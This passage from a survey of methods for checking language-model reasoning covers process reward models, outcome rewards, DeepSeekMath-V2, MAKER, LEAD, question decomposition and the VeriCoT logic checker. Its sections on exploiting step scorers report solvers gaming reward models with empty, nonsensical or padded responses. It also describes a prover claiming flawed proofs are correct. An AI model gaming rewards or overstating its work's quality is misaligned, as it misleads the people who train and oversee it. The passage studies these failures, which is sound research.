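| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The reward model trained on continuations was the worst at finding errors but the best at choosing right answers. A majority vote chose slightly better than that model, at 66.2%. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, the model trained on continuations accepted only 41% of sound solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87%. This would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been mislabeled. On the easy GSM8K problems, the continuation labels worked best.

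A developer who looks only at the last column could mistake the worst checker for the best. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this had happened with earlier reward models. Seven models from other groups caught, on average, only 10% to 28% of the errors in ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer. Four of them gave the last step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models had become more like outcome reward models.

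As a remedy, the Qwen team kept a training example only if the continuations and a judging model agreed on where the error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as training on the full set with the judging model's labels. The team's final reward models, trained on a larger filtered set, found 54% and 58% of the errors in reasoning that reached right answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) does without known answers and uses more computation for verification instead.

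### The case for rewarding only the answer

Outcome rewards are easy to apply on a large scale because they need only an answer key, or a set of tests if the task is to write a program. R1-Zero's training run in *DeepSeek-R1* had 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. By comparison, people labelled the reasoning steps in 75,000 solutions for PRM800K. A simple rule is also harder to fool than a learned reward model. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit them during long runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

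An earlier version of DeepSeek's report recorded a failed attempt to use process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the report gave two further reasons for dropping them: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) takes the success of outcome-trained models as a sign that the statistical advantage of step labels may be less fundamental than researchers had thought.

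In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome rewards improve the reasoning itself. Their proof concerns GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

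Let p be the share of solutions with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, so the two kinds of solution differ from the average by

correct reasoning: α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

flawed reasoning: β − μ = −p(α − β)

When α is greater than β, correct reasoning receives more than the average reward and flawed reasoning receives less, so training increases p. For example, if p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning receives 0.64 more than that, and flawed reasoning receives 0.16 less.

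These are averages over all flawed solutions. If solutions with one kind of flaw, such as guessing from a pattern, reach the right answer 80% of the time, they also receive a higher reward than the average of 0.26, and training reinforces that flaw. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then strengthen bad reasoning.

Earlier researchers had found that a model without outcome training, given enough attempts at each problem, solves as many problems as the trained one. This suggested that training only makes the model produce solutions it could already find more often. Wen and colleagues tested this by counting an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was less clear on two easier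 tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on a test with many physics questions.

A model with eight billion parameters checked the reasoning in each chain several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. They also tracked the reasoning during their own training run. From the start, a growing share of right answers came from sound reasoning, but the answers improved faster than the reasoning. After 180 training steps, the model being trained answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those right answers still came from flawed reasoning.

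### How models exploit a step scorer

A reward model only approximates good reasoning, and training pushes the solver towards whatever scores well. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a simple test, which is to train a model on a process reward model's scores and see whether the trained model's accuracy rises with them. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the agent's process reward kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not help, because the scores from all of them kept rising.

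In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a solver learned to exploit a reward model by writing empty or nonsensical responses that the model rated highly. A second reward model, trained without human step labels, resisted exploitation for much longer. The solver's responses eventually became very short, but they still made sense. One correctly split the equation |2n − 7| = 3 into the cases 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but did not solve for n. To find out why the second model was more robust, the researchers replaced the human labels in PRM800K with its verdicts and trained a third model on them in the ordinary way. The empty and nonsensical responses disappeared, which suggests that the difference came from the labels.

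*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a common method that adds the average score of the reasoning steps to the reward for a right answer. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on final answers alone.

Averaging the step scores makes it easy for a model to raise its score by adding trivial steps. If four steps score 0.99 and one wrong step scores 0.10, the average is 0.81. Ten more trivial steps at 0.99 raise it to 0.93, although the error is still there. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, would remove the incentive to add steps, but it would favour short solutions because every extra step lowers the product.

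### Using step scores to choose the training examples

Ye and colleagues therefore kept the step scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, has the solver write more solutions than training will use and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. It keeps the solutions with the highest average step scores from the first group, and either a random selection or those with the lowest scores from the second. Training then uses only the outcome reward. PROF also discards solutions that reach the right answer in too many steps or only one, which makes padding less useful.

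One solution it is meant to remove is for a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The solution starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. These wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine, so the deductions from the result are invalid, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics tests. Two of the solvers are Qwen models and the third is a Llama model.

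| Solver | Answers only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The reward model was trained on Qwen solutions, which may explain why adding its scores to the reward harmed the Llama model most. Choosing wrong answers at random was safer for Llama because it relies less on the scores.

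The filter's headline figure of 66% overstates how well it singles out hidden errors. Before training, 26% of the larger Qwen model's right answers had flawed reasoning, as judged by a Claude model. The filter removed 66% of these flawed solutions by discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were therefore still flawed.

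Claude found flawed reasoning behind 6% of the correct answers from models trained with PROF and 8% of those from models trained with outcome rewards alone. Outcome training may therefore have removed most of the flawed reasoning, as Wen and colleagues would predict, although the 26% and 8% figures come from different sets of solutions. The rubric rewards that reduced miracle steps had a similarly modest effect when people judged the reasoning.

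### Rewarding a proof and an accurate verdict on it

PROF still depends on known answers, which a proof problem may not have. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a trained checker. Mathematicians first scored model-written proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The checker learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the checker's prediction.

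With this reward, the checker could invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward if it predicted the right score. The researchers trained a second model to rate whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and multiplied the checker's reward by this rating. The average quality of the checker's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, though the second model itself measured that quality.

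The prover, the model that writes the proofs, had to judge its own work too. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the checker easily found mistakes. Its new reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its self-criticism)

When the self-criticism gets full marks, a prover that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and nothing if it scores it 1. For a proof with minor errors, it earns 0.62 if its verdict is accurate and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The prover earns the full reward only by writing a rigorous proof and recognising it as one, so it has an incentive to find and fix mistakes before finishing.

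As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the checker needed new examples. For each new proof, the system ran the checker many times and had the second model review any faults it reported. If enough reviews confirmed the most serious criticism, the proof received the low score that came with it. If no run produced a valid criticism, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every run of the checker misses the same error, the flawed proof receives a 1 and trains the next checker to accept that error.

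Human experts graded the final results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. These scores also depended on a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The researchers did not run the same search with a prover trained only on final answers, so the results do not show how much of the success came from the new rewards.

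## Experiments that split a task into separately checked steps

Training can make the steps of a chain more reliable, but the model still writes them in a single pass. With decomposition, an operator instead splits the task into parts and gives each part its own model call with only the information it needs. A checker can then judge each answer separately before later parts build on it.

### From long tasks to short questions

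Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made an early case for working this way in *The spectrum* (2022), part of an essay. They distinguish two reasons to trust a result. A system may have done well on many similar tasks, or people may understand what each part does and how the parts fit together. The second reason is why engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work.

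To supervise a model's process in this way, a designer has to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. In a review of the evidence on iron supplements, the designer might use one call to the model only to determine whether a particular study was a randomised trial. A person can judge that answer without knowing whether the final advice is right. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to help with tasks whose outcome nobody can observe in time, such as forecasts over decades, and to keep systems from gaming measures of the outcome. They also expected pressure to train whole systems on outcomes instead, which can almost always improve any single measure of success but soon makes the parts lose their separate meanings.

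Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model split the task itself. A first call listed easier subproblems, and later calls solved them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. In one test the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The first call produced a series of lists, each one word longer than the last. Each later call only had to add one letter to the previous answer, such as a "g" to "ke".

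With lists of 4 words, a GPT-3 model got 94% right when the task was split into parts and 84% with an ordinary chain. With 12 words, the figures were 74% and 32%. Between these lengths, each extra word reduced accuracy by an average of about 3% in relative terms for the split version and 11% for the ordinary chain. The split version still became less accurate on longer lists because nothing checked the parts.

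### Subquestions in separate contexts

A model can also write subquestions and answer them in a single pass. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether answering them in separate calls makes a difference. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote subquestions about when each band formed. In one version, it wrote and answered both subquestions in one pass. In the other, a new call answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers, 1996 and 2004.

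The table gives averages in percent over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests. The last row shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Measure | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one pass | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
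| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions alone made the answer depend more on the written steps, but only answering them in separate calls gave some protection against the user's suggestion. The prompt for a call asking when The Shins formed doesn't include the user's belief about the two bands.

Separate calls were less accurate than an ordinary chain. The model got 79.7% right when given worked examples without reasoning, and separate calls improved on that score only a third as much as the chain did. Some subquestions made no sense without the context that the researchers had removed, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable question instead of rephrasing it.

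Radhakrishnan and colleagues count the larger effect of planted mistakes as a gain in faithfulness, but it also means that a wrong subanswer does more damage. Decomposition therefore makes a checker both more necessary and more useful. Their experiment had no checker for individual facts, only a model that picked the most preferable of five samples. They tested one model, a relative of Claude 1.3.

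### One call for every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps and checked each one. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In tests from 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

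MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that uses a different disk. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. The next call receives both, but none of the reasoning behind them.

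A program asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. If the right answer wins by k votes after the wrong one has received a votes, that sequence of votes has probability pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The first is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, so the right answer wins with probability

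1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task with s steps, the chance that every vote comes out right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With 20 disks, s is 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575. If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. Without voting (k = 1), the chance of a perfect solution is about one in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. With k = 3 it is 34%, and with k = 4 it is 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Reaching a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per move on average.

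The method depends on giving each call a small part of the task. If each call had to make 1,000 moves, it would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the whole task would cost roughly 23,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

Before the vote, MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens, is in the wrong format, or gives a position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It doesn't try to repair these replies, because a malformed reply often comes from confused reasoning. In replies longer than about 700 tokens, roughly one move in ten was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand in shorter replies. In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 1 was lying on disk 2. It therefore found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and it repeated the same arguments until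 it reached the length limit.

### A million moves without an error

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Tests on a random selection of moves indicated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, this requires an error rate below about 0.4% per vote. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, which suggested that errors were mostly random.

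The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One run cannot establish a success rate of 95%, but the voting matched the theory. The first three votes decided the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided shrank exponentially after that.

Move 10,241 was the exception and took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and one peg held 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In many replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. It then wrote 13 at the start of the list in some of these replies and at the end in others, so the program counted two different wrong answers, and neither overtook the right one. If the model had recorded the position the same way each time, all of these votes would have gone to a single wrong answer.

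The researchers gave the model both the strategy and the division into single moves, so it only had to carry out a known procedure. They present the puzzle as a test of execution and acknowledge that a short program would also solve it. Apart from the rules for discarding replies, the only check was agreement between samples, and no part of the system tested whether a move was legal. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper from 2026, calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy" and distinguishes it from a deterministic check. Such redundancy removes random errors but does not remove correlated ones.

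### Moves that a vote gets wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors are correlated on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It starts with a row of n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers, from left to right. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a correct strategy and each call made one move.

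On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. More voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win on such a move. If 40% of the replies are right and 60% agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by k = 3 votes, and less than 2% of the time when k = 10. The next call sees only the position it receives, so it has no earlier text that could reveal the mistake.

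Most of these errors came from copying the board rather than choosing the move. The o4-mini model tended to drop a checker from a long row of reds, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blues. Pushkin and Abbé connect this with a known weakness of transformers in copying long runs of identical symbols. The Towers of Hanoi avoids such runs because its disks are numbered. They suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this. A program that counted the cells would reject every board with a missing or extra checker, much as MAKER rejects positions with missing disks. The voting system in their comparison had no such filter, so they did not test all of MAKER.

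Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when it seems unsure. It works as follows for each move:

1. The model predicts the next move several times in separate calls. If all the predictions agree, the program accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. The program discards any prediction from the earlier position that contradicts the move it has already accepted.
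4. It takes the prediction for the current move from each remaining sequence and repeats the process until one answer leads by three votes.

GPT-5.2's hardest move for n = 15 shows why starting earlier helps. The model got that move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. In nearly all the failures from one move earlier, the model's first move was already wrong. The program discards those sequences because they contradict the accepted move, so almost every remaining vote from that starting point is right.

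The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each method solved, usually over 50 runs.

| Model | n | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
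| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle for n = 14 and n = 16 but none for n = 15 or n = 17. Neither length alone nor a single error rate for all steps can explain this, because one hard move determines the result. LEAD did worse than voting for Qwen at n = 14, although Pushkin and Abbé write that it consistently does better.

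LEAD can still accept an error that all the first predictions share. If 95% of replies make the same mistake, all 17 replies in a set will make it 42% of the time, while all 70 in a larger set will make it only 3% of the time. False agreement was so frequent for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16 that the researchers raised the number of first predictions to 70. This made LEAD about 21 times as expensive as voting for GPT-5.2, compared with about five times for o4-mini at n = 13.

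The hard moves differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that combining models might help, since a second model would often be reliable where the first is not, but they do not test this.

### Checking a finished chain in parts

Decomposition can also help a checker find errors in a chain that a model has already written in one pass. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first have a model identify the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The checker then sees only the step and its premises. In their tests on mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

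The links between steps also show which later steps an error affects. If a chain gives the perimeter of a 4-by-8-metre garden as 32 metres instead of 24, it may then calculate that fencing at 5 dollars a metre costs 160 dollars. The multiplication is correct but relies on a false premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, and a program can find all such errors by following the links from each faulty step. A later step that doesn't use the perimeter stays valid.

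The checker may be unable to verify a step if the model misses one of its premises. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions and 90% in solutions from the harder MATH dataset. If a step in a MATH solution has three premises and the misses are independent, the checker receives all three about 72% of the time.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Graph of Verification* (AAAI 2026) that the right size for each separately checked part depends on the text. Their checker, GoV, can judge a single equation using only its direct premises, or a whole paragraph using everything before it.

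They tested the smallest parts on triangles of sums. The first row has up to eight four-digit numbers, and each number in the rows below is the sum of the two neighbours above it. A first row of eight numbers requires 28 additions. Half the triangles contained one wrong digit, and the checker had to find the faulty sum or report that there was none. The table shows the same F1 score that ProcessBench uses.

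| Qwen2.5 model | 2 numbers, whole | 2 numbers, in parts | 8 numbers, whole | 8 numbers, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 82.3 | 97.1 | 51.5 | 70.7 |
| 14 billion | 97.1 | 99.0 | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| 32 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 56.3 | 91.4 |
| 72 billion | 99.6 | 98.7 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

With two numbers there is only one sum to check, so splitting the task changes little for the larger models. With eight numbers, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest when given the whole triangle, but it was almost perfect when given each sum separately. The whole-triangle prompt included an instruction to examine every equation, and the largest model's written reasoning seemed to do so, but the model still missed errors that it could find in separate sums.

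ProcessBench is the more useful test, because a calculator would check these sums perfectly. On ProcessBench, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as one part and gave the checker all the earlier paragraphs, because premises are hard to extract from ordinary prose. The table gives percentages.

| Checker and test | Errors located, whole | Errors located, in parts | Sound solutions accepted, whole | Sound solutions accepted, in parts |
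|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 45.3 | 64.4 | 91.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, OlympiadBench | 33.7 | 49.4 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 38.4 | 65.1 | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OlympiadBench | 30.9 | 57.0 | 90.0 | 64.6 |

Both models located many more errors when they checked one paragraph at a time. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and Llama rejected more than a third of the sound olympiad solutions.

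GoV also did better than checking against minimal premises. With Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, F1 was 60.7 when the whole solution was checked at once, 66.5 with minimal premises and 75.2 with GoV, which checked each paragraph with full context. Some of the difference may be due to the prompts, because the figures come from different groups' runs. Fang and colleagues took the first from the ProcessBench leaderboard and the second from a public reply by the premise method's developers.

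### Who checks the decomposition

Suppose an operator splits the problem of the larger garden into four questions. The first is how long the garden is, and the answer is 8 metres. The second is what 4 × 8 is, and the answer is 32. The third is how much 32 metres of fencing cost at 5 dollars a metre, and the answer is 160 dollars. The fourth is how much that is with a voucher for 10 dollars off, and the answer is 150 dollars.

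All four answers are correct, and any number of votes would confirm them. But the final result is wrong, because the second question asks for the area when the problem needs the perimeter. The owner should pay 110 dollars. A checker given one question at a time cannot detect this error. Detecting it requires comparing the list of questions with the original problem, which takes the wide context that decomposition was meant to remove.

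Most of the difficulty may lie in choosing the subquestions. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues had the model list its subquestions and answer them in a single pass. This raised overall accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%, although the gain was larger on problems with at least five steps (39.1% to 45.2%). When a person wrote the right decomposition by hand, the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who can break a problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. Examples of how to split word problems did not teach the model to split other kinds of question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

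Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that decomposition is itself a subtask, so a model can do it and a checker can judge the result. Meyerson and colleagues tried this in a small experiment on multiplying large numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and others voted on the proposals. The system split the parts again, up to a fixed depth, and also voted on the solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, more than it solved in a single call.

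Multiplication has well-known decompositions, and a bad one soon produces obviously wrong results. A vote offers less protection when the problem is easy to misread. If most of the proposed decompositions for the garden problem calculate the area, the vote will choose the area, even if that is a misreading. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems for which nobody can find a suitable decomposition at an acceptable cost.

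### Errors between the parts

A model can split a task well and still make mistakes when it combines the results. In the last-letter test, the model rarely picked a wrong letter, and most errors happened when it joined the pieces, as when it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte" again. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in a test of turning commands into sequences of actions, where the split method got 99.7% right and an ordinary chain got 16.2%. Of the split method's 13 failures, 7 came from treating "after" as "and". In one of these, the model translated both halves of the command correctly but put them in the wrong order.

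An early error can also cause errors in later calls. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) considers a system that works out value-added tax in five parts. If the first part puts a transaction in the wrong category, the parts that determine the country, rate and exemptions may all go wrong. The system's accuracy is then not simply the product of the parts' accuracies. Two parts that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases if their errors are unrelated, but in 90% if they fail on the same cases. Misinterpreted output from the first part can push the figure below 81%.

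For some tasks, the handoffs hurt performance more than the separation helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from PlanCraft, a planning task in which every step depends on earlier ones. Every way of dividing it among several agents did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The paper attributes this to each agent passing on only a summary of what it knows, so the next has to reconstruct the rest. The Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because the position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs.

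People who check isolated parts make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. At least four judges then assessed each step without seeing the review or the other steps. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

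With the best settings, it rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so widely that other settings did much worse. The researchers looked more closely at one of these other settings, which had accepted 9 false claims. In 8 of the 9, the judges had overlooked a missing key piece of evidence, the kind of omission that Park and colleagues' readers also tended to miss. The same setting rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the argument contributed to 8 of those rejections.

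One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim was plausible because, in the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". Elsewhere, the reviewer made clear that they were adults, for instance by mentioning that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation conveyed this. The judges' verdict was reasonable given the text they had, and the error arose because the decomposition left out the evidence of the characters' ages.

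## Translating steps into code or formal logic

Models and people who check reasoning by reading it tend to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly. A program that runs a calculation or tests a deduction by the rules of logic isn't prone to the same oversights, and how convincing a step sounds doesn't affect its result. But it can only check steps written in a language it can process, so the chain has to be translated first, usually by a language model that can make mistakes in the translation.

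### Chains written as programs

Two methods from 2022, program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting, avoid the translation by having the model write its chain as a program in the first place. The computer runs the program and returns the answer. Take the garden that is 4 metres wide and twice as long, with fencing at 5 dollars a metre and a voucher for 10 dollars off. A model might write:

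```
width = 4
length = 2 * width
fence = width * length
cost = 5 * fence - 10
```

The computer will not miscalculate any line of this program, and the answer depends on the written steps unless the model puts a remembered answer into the last line. But the program returns 150 dollars instead of 110 because the third line calculates the area instead of the perimeter.

Running the chain as code removes calculation errors but does not correct a misreading of the problem. This limits the benefit, because few of the wrong chains that Wei and colleagues examined had only arithmetic errors.

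A stricter program could catch this mistake by keeping track of units. Multiplying 4 metres by 8 metres gives 32 square metres, and multiplying that by a price per metre does not give dollars. But the program would accept an answer of 12 metres of fence, which a model would get by adding the width and length only once, because the units are right.

### An argument turned into formulas

Many chains contain deductions as well as calculations. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such chains. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver program called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established. If it doesn't, the model looks for a premise that would support the step in the question, a source document or common sense.

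In one example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

| Step in the chain | Formula, in words | Premise the step needs | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | Charlie's birth year is 2005, he lives with Bob, and Bob is his parent. | The same statement | The question |
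| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Charlie's age in 2023 ≤ 18 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | For every x, if x is at most 18 and lives with a parent, x qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | The source document |
| Charlie qualifies. | Charlie qualifies. | None | – |

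To test whether the second step follows, the solver assumes that the step is false and looks for values that satisfy everything else:

birth year = 2005, age ≤ 2023 − birth year, age > 18

No age is both at most 18 and above 18, so the step must be true if the premises are. The third step follows because everyone who is 18 or younger is under 21. The last step needs no new premise.

A step can fail in three ways. It is untranslatable if the model can't express it as a formula after several attempts, contradictory if it conflicts with what the chain has established, and ungrounded if the model finds no premises that support it.

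By Feng and colleagues' own definitions, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, although they write that it would. The premise sets only an upper limit on his age, so an age of 10 satisfies both the premise and the false step. The solver would find a contradiction only if it also had a lower limit, such as the fact that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 by the end of 2022. Without that limit, the false step is merely ungrounded, and the model searches for a premise to support it. If the model invents one that conflicts with nothing else, the solver will accept the step.

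The solver therefore shows which premises a reader must believe to accept a chain, but not whether to believe them. Feng and colleagues give "the sky is purple" as a premise that could pass. To catch such premises, they have a language model judge each one, which brings back the risk that the checker may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the chain. On tax-law questions, the judge rated 93.5% of the premises from the documents as properly supported and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable.

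The translation can also introduce errors. In the paper's sample output, the formula limits Charlie's age to at most 18, but the comment beside it reads "charlie age <18". The solver ignores comments, so this mistake is harmless, but the same mistake in the formula would have changed the claim being tested.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that also translated the steps into formal logic. ProofWriter contains small puzzles with explicit facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The table's figures are percentages, and the fourth column can be calculated from the other three.

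| Test | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, failed chains | Right answers, passed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 61 | 94.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 80 | 84.3 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 79 | 87.0 |

A chain passes only if the model can translate every step and every step follows, so at least 45% of the ProofWriter chains and 15% of the tax-law chains were fully translatable. The true shares are probably higher, since some chains will have failed for reasons other than translation.

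Passing the check is strong evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, where the questions come with their own rules. It is weak evidence on BioASQ, where chains that failed reached the right answer almost as often as those that passed. A rejected chain with a right answer may contain a hidden error, or it may be sound reasoning that the model couldn't translate, and only someone who reads the steps can tell which.

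Most chains leave premises unstated. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly all the chains that passed therefore relied on premises that a language model had supplied.

VeriCoT's error reports can also help a model revise its chain. After revision, the pass rate rose by an average of 46% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 25% into about 37%. The share of chains that both passed and had the right answer rose by 41%. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on chains that had passed, or to prefer chains that passed over those that failed. This raised the pass rate by 18% in relative terms. Some of these gains may come from chains becoming easier to translate rather than better reasoned.

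### Checking what a machine can and auditing the rest

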